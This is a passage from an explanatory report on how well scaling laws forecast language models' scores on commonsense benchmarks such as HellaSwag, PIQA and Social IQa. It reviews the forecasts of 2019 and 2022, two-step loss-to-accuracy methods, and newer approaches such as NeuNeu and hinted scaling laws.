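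Leading models also reason before they answer, which can raise their scores without changing what they learned from pretraining. Similarly, a person who blurts out "walk" may notice the problem with the car wash after thinking about the trip step by step. SimpleBench scores include this effect. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the standard prompt asks most models to think step by step, and OpenAI's early reasoning models did so without the instruction. The prompt also tells models to "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test with many unrealistic options.

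Better reasoning may still depend on pretraining, because a model that never learned that a car must be at the car wash to be washed can't recall it by reasoning for longer. But the score depends on both a model's knowledge and how well it uses that knowledge, so two models with the same knowledge can score differently if one has had more training in looking for tricks.

To measure what pretraining contributes, researchers need to test a model zero-shot, before any further training and without letting it reason before it answers. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues could do this with Gopher because they had access to the pretrained model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the pretrained versions of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on them.

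## Can scaling results forecast what larger models will know?

Developers want to know what a model will learn from a larger training run before they pay for it. Researchers try to forecast this by fitting curves to the scores of smaller models. Two such forecasts for commonsense benchmarks, from 2019 and 2022, are now old enough to check.

### The 2019 forecast

In the paper that introduced HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues estimated how much pretraining a model would need to match people on it. The best existing model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. They plotted models' accuracy against the logarithm of pretraining time, measured in equivalent hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics processor (GPU) of the time. By extending a straight line through the results, they estimated that a model would reach human accuracy after 10<sup>9</sup> GPU hours, or more than 100,000 years on one GPU, assuming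 no improvement in algorithms or computing.

The models in that plot had been fine-tuned on HellaSwag's training questions, so later fine-tuned models are the fairest comparison. RoBERTa scored about 85% later in 2019. In 2021, an 11-billion-parameter model called UNICORN scored 93.9%, less than two points below human accuracy, after training on HellaSwag and five other commonsense datasets. GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023 with ten worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

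To compare these models with the forecast, we can convert GPU hours into arithmetic operations. An RTX 2080 Ti performs at most about 13 trillion standard operations per second, so a billion hours comes to roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Most of the other figures below come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-4's figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the model's compute.

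| Model | Pretraining operations | HellaSwag | How it learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 47.3% | fine-tuning |
| RoBERTa-large | about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about 85% | fine-tuning |
| UNICORN | under 10<sup>23</sup> | 93.9% | fine-tuning |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | ten examples in the prompt |
| *2019 forecast* | *about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>* | *95.6%* | *fine-tuning* |

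For fine-tuned models, the forecast was much too pessimistic. UNICORN came close to human accuracy with several hundred times less compute than forecast. A straight line from BERT-Large to the forecast would put RoBERTa at about 58%, far below its actual score. GPT-4's compute was close to the forecast, but this is partly a coincidence, because it was tested differently.

One reason for the error is that developers improved the training recipe, as with the changes that turned BERT into RoBERTa.

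Another reason is how the test was built. Filtering the questions with BERT-Large had lowered the score of the strongest model on the plot. When Zellers and colleagues instead filtered the how-to questions with the smaller BERT-Base, BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with 45% on the how-to questions in the final test. A model somewhat stronger than the filter could therefore gain many points at once, and a line through the 2019 scores would not show that jump.

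A billion GPU hours no longer makes a training run infeasible, because developers now use many thousands of much faster processors at once.

### The 2022 forecast

Hoffmann, Li and colleagues made a similar forecast from the zero-shot scores of Gopher and its five smaller relatives. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, then extended it to human accuracy. The slopes in this table come from repeating the calculation with their published scores:

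| Benchmark | Human level used | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95% | 14.2 | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 95% | 4.8 | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 94% | 5.7 | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 84% | 2.1 | over 10<sup>18</sup> |

These estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The HellaSwag line predicts about 85% for Gopher, which scored 79.1%, so the gains were already slowing. A line through only the two largest models would raise the required size from 1.4 trillion parameters to about 120 trillion.

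The format of the test affects the forecast even more. Social IQa scores improved when the prompt included worked examples, especially for the larger models. The straight-line method puts human accuracy at about 10<sup>27</sup> parameters using the zero-shot scores and about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> using the same models' scores after 64 examples, a difference of ten orders of magnitude.

GPT-4 reached 95% on HellaSwag a year after the forecast, but its size is not public, so we can't check whether this took the predicted 1.4 trillion parameters. On WinoGrande it scored 87.5% with five examples, still short of the human level. With only 11 billion parameters, UNICORN had already scored 83.2% on Social IQa, almost the human level. The forecast of more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters therefore applies only to models not trained on the task.

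Training data was the main factor the forecast held fixed. All six models processed about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Later developers used far more, including the Allen Institute for AI for its open OLMo 2 models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasting errors for two OLMo 2 models, from which we can work out their approximate scores. The table also includes the pretrained-only version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek tested in 2024.

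| Model | Parameters | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's 7B relative | 7.1B | 300 billion | 67.9% | 77.6% | 52.9% | 63.1% |
| Gopher | 280B | 300 billion | 79.2% | 81.4% | 55.3% | 71.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.9B | 4 trillion | about 82% | about 81% | about 60% | – |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.2B | 5 trillion | about 83% | about 82% | about 62% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | about 15 trillion | about 89% | about 86% | – | about 85% |

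The two Gopher models had ten worked examples and the OLMo models had five. Llama had ten on HellaSwag, five on WinoGrande and none on PIQA.

OLMo 2 7B roughly matched or beat Gopher on all three tests they share, with a fortieth of the parameters. It scored about 14 points higher on HellaSwag than the Gopher-family model of the same size. The extra training text probably explains much of this, although OLMo also used different text filtering and a newer design. On WinoGrande, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 14 points higher than Gopher with only 1.4 times as many parameters. Based on the 2022 line, a gain that large would take more than 200 times as many parameters.

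The forecast therefore underestimated what pretraining could achieve. But it was probably too optimistic about a model trained on only 300 billion tokens, the condition it specified. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, a fixed amount of data limits accuracy just as a fixed model size does, so even a model with 1.4 trillion parameters might never have reached 95% on HellaSwag with that much data.

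### Predicting the loss first, then the score

Later forecasts account for both model size and the amount of training data, and many have two steps. The first estimates how well the model will predict text, and the second converts that estimate into a predicted accuracy.

The intermediate step helps because a model can improve without becoming more accurate. Suppose that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.4. If training raises the first to 0.3 and lowers the second to 0.35, the loss falls, but accuracy doesn't change because the model still picks the wrong answer.

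Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, applied this idea to average scores. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. For the second step, they used the formula

Error = ε − k × e<sup>−γL</sup>

Here L is the validation loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the results of smaller models. The error is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over 17 tests. Six of these are commonsense tests, counting two versions of HellaSwag separately.

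They then forecast the average error of 6.9-billion-parameter models, using runs that took 20 times less compute. The forecasts were off by between 0.05% and 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text. For HellaSwag alone, they were off by 26% to 82%. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast that is off by 26% would be about 22% or 38%.

Averages are easier to predict because the errors on different tests partly cancel out. If forecasts for 17 tests are typically off by five points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is typically off by 1.2 points. The smallest error, 0.05%, was probably also lucky, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit.

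### Can the method predict a single benchmark?

Bhagia and colleagues got better results on individual benchmarks by measuring the loss on the benchmark itself. Their "task loss" shows how improbable a model finds the correct answers, adjusted for length. The first step predicts this loss from the number of parameters, N, and tokens, D:

L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

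Accuracy = a / (1 + e<sup>−k(L − L<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) + b

To fit the constants, they trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The ladder took about 1% of the compute needed to train the two OLMo 2 models whose scores they wanted to predict.

The table shows how far off the forecasts were, in percentage points. The last two columns show what OLMo 2 7B would gain from doubling its parameters or its training tokens, according to the published formulas. The published constants are rounded, so these gains are approximate.

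| Benchmark | Error, 7B | Error, 13B | Gain from twice the parameters | Gain from twice the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

These are good forecasts, given that the 7B model used about 80 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder and the 13B model about 200 times as much. But every error is at least as large as the predicted gain from doubling the tokens. A developer could therefore use the ladder to estimate roughly how well a model will perform, but not to predict with confidence how much additional text would help. Two forecasts from the same formula may share some of their error, though, so the difference between them could be more accurate than either forecast.

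The formulas suggest that 7B models would gain more from added size than from added data on HellaSwag and Social IQa, while on PIQA the two matter about equally. This is weak evidence about the kinds of knowledge involved, because quite different constants can fit the same small set of runs. For example, the Social IQa formula implies that no model could score above about 64%, whatever its size or amount of training text. The 13B model already scored close to that and exceeded its forecast by more than the 7B model did, so the true ceiling is probably higher.

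The forecasts also cover only some commonsense tests. Bhagia and colleagues left WinoGrande out of their main results because its scores were noisy. When they tried it, their forecast of the 7B model's score was off by 8.9% of the actual score, compared with 1.4% for HellaSwag. In general, tests whose loss fluctuated more between successive checkpoints of a small model were harder to predict.

For their main forecasts, they scored the text of each answer. When they instead labelled the options with letters and had the models reply with one, accuracy stayed at chance, jumped suddenly and then rose slowly. Each model's jump came at about the same point in training on every test, after roughly 290 billion tokens for the 7B model and 170 billion for the 13B model. The models had probably learned to answer with letters, since they are unlikely to have learned science, social behaviour and the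 properties of objects all at once. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for the sudden rise in Wu and colleagues' CommonsenseQA scores. It also means that small models can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

### Which proxy, and are two steps needed?

Bhagia and colleagues compared three proxy metrics, which are measures used to predict accuracy: task loss, the loss on ordinary web text, and a version of task loss that also accounts for the wrong answers. None was best on every commonsense test. The third reduced the prediction error for the 7B model from 3.1 points to 1.9 on CommonsenseQA and from 1.2 to 0.5 on Social IQa, but raised it from 1.2 to 5.9 on HellaSwag.

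Krajewski and colleagues argue that it is better to predict accuracy directly than to predict loss first and convert it into accuracy. In their experiments, two-step forecasts were off by an average of more than four points, compared with 1.5 for their direct formula. The two-step curves often fit the smaller models more closely, but errors in the predicted loss grew in the conversion to accuracy.

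Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one, their average error rose above 30 points. The two results are compatible, because Bhagia and colleagues fitted a merged formula with seven constants to the final scores of 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted a simpler formula to many more runs. A direct forecast seems to work well when the formula is simple and there are enough runs to fit it.

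### How often do scores follow a predictable curve?

The studies above mostly used benchmarks on which small models already did better than chance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at all 46 tests for which Gadre and colleagues had results. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple curve. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

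CommonsenseQA was one of the tests on which scores rose and fell, instead of climbing steadily, as the loss of Gadre and colleagues' models improved. But in DataDecide, which used another set of models, CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve. The two projects used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. The irregularity may therefore come from how one group ran the test rather than from how models acquire commonsense.

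Some irregular results come from testing errors. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments marked wrong answers as correct in Social IQa, so a model that learned more about people could get a lower score. Lourie and colleagues noticed this and left the benchmark out of their analysis.

The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web pages, models trained on two corpora, C4 and RedPajama, performed the same on HellaSwag at a given loss. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to perform much better at a given loss. Loss on code is a poor basis for comparing the two corpora because a model can be bad at predicting code without knowing any less about everyday activities.

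Krajewski and colleagues say their results challenge the view that benchmark scores are unpredictable. Their formula fit all 12 of their benchmarks reasonably well, though they did not test CommonsenseQA. They require that the mix of training text stay the same and that the runs used for fitting exceed a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tests. When they extrapolated from smaller runs to larger ones, they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance.

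The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues included tests that were too hard for most of the models, and they counted a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-shaped curve fitted it. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and trained larger models. The same test could easily be irregular in the first study and regular in the second.

A developer may not know that a test has a threshold until a model has passed that threshold. This hardly matters for HellaSwag and PIQA, because even small models do better than chance on them. But if every affordable model scores at chance on a new commonsense test, the formula can't forecast how larger models will do on it.

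### Newer forecasting methods

Two methods from 2026 address different parts of this problem. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu, which learns from past training runs how scores tend to develop. They trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, covering 66 tests. To make a forecast, NeuNeu receives:

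1. the model's scores during the first 20% of its training run;
2. the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual pieces of text, without averaging them;
3. the amount of further training before the score to be predicted.

It then predicts scores during the remaining 80% of the run. Across the 66 tests, it was off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The curve even had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true future loss. The tests included five commonsense benchmarks:

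| Benchmark | S-shaped curve | Past scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

The middle column shows results for a version of the network given only the earlier scores. Most of the improvement comes from those scores, and the text probabilities add less. On WinoGrande, the network barely outperformed the curve.

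NeuNeu worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, much larger than any in its training data. But it needed measurements from the first fifth of each larger model's training run, so a developer can't use it to predict what a model will know before the run starts. It is better suited to predicting what more training will add to an existing model. It also gives a range for each forecast. The ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time, so they are fairly reliable.

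van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled tests on which small models score near zero. They made each question easier by giving the model part of a worked solution. With enough help, even small models solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints get longer. The researchers fitted one formula to model size and the amount of help together, then used it to predict how a larger model would do with no help.

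For example, they predicted a large model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The large model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within three points, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. In this case, the hints came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions. Across GSM8K and two harder tests, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

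van Adrichem and colleagues report no results on commonsense benchmarks, and the method may not transfer easily. A maths solution has many steps, so a hint can reveal some of them without giving away the answer. A commonsense question often depends on a single fact. If a model has to decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash, telling it that the car must be there gives away nearly everything. Its score would then show whether it can use the fact, not whether it learned the fact from its training text.

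### From an average score to a single fact

A larger model's average score across many tests is the easiest result to predict, as long as its training text is similar to that of the models used to make the forecast and the forecast doesn't extrapolate too far beyond them. But a forecast of the average can be accurate even if the forecasts for the commonsense tests in it are badly wrong.

For a single established benchmark, a forecast error of one to four points is realistic under good conditions. That is accurate enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but often not to tell whether twice as much text would help. It also gives little information about when a model will match people, because near the top of a flat curve a small change in the predicted score changes the required size enormously, as the 2022 forecast showed.

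There is much less evidence about forecasting one kind of knowledge. The colour test by Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues allows a simple check, because it covers a narrow topic and includes several model sizes. A straight line through the scores of the two smallest GPT-3 models predicts that the largest will name the typical colour of 79% of the objects, close to its actual score of 82.3%. A line through the two smaller PaLM models predicts about 95% for the largest, which scored only 80.8%, about 14 points lower. Benchmarks don't fill this gap in the evidence, because each one mixes many kinds of knowledge. A correct forecast for PIQA, for example, doesn't show whether the model will know more about cooking or about tools.

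Forecasts are least reliable for a single fact. In one Social IQa item, Kai gives a friend a meaningful gift to gauge the friend's interest before asking for a date, and the model has to say what Kai will want to do next. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues list the models with 417 million, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters as getting this item right. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is not on the list, so it apparently got the item wrong although a smaller model got it right. Krajewski and colleagues cite a similar observation by OpenAI's researchers about GPT-4, that performance on individual problems can fall with scale even when the overall trend is smooth.

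A model that assigns two answers almost equal probability can switch between them after a slight change in training. A model may also get an item right without having learned the fact it tests, especially when there are only two or three options.

A developer could estimate the odds that a model will know an encyclopedic fact, such as someone's birthplace, by counting the relevant documents in a planned corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for quiz questions. This is much harder for commonsense because people seldom state it.
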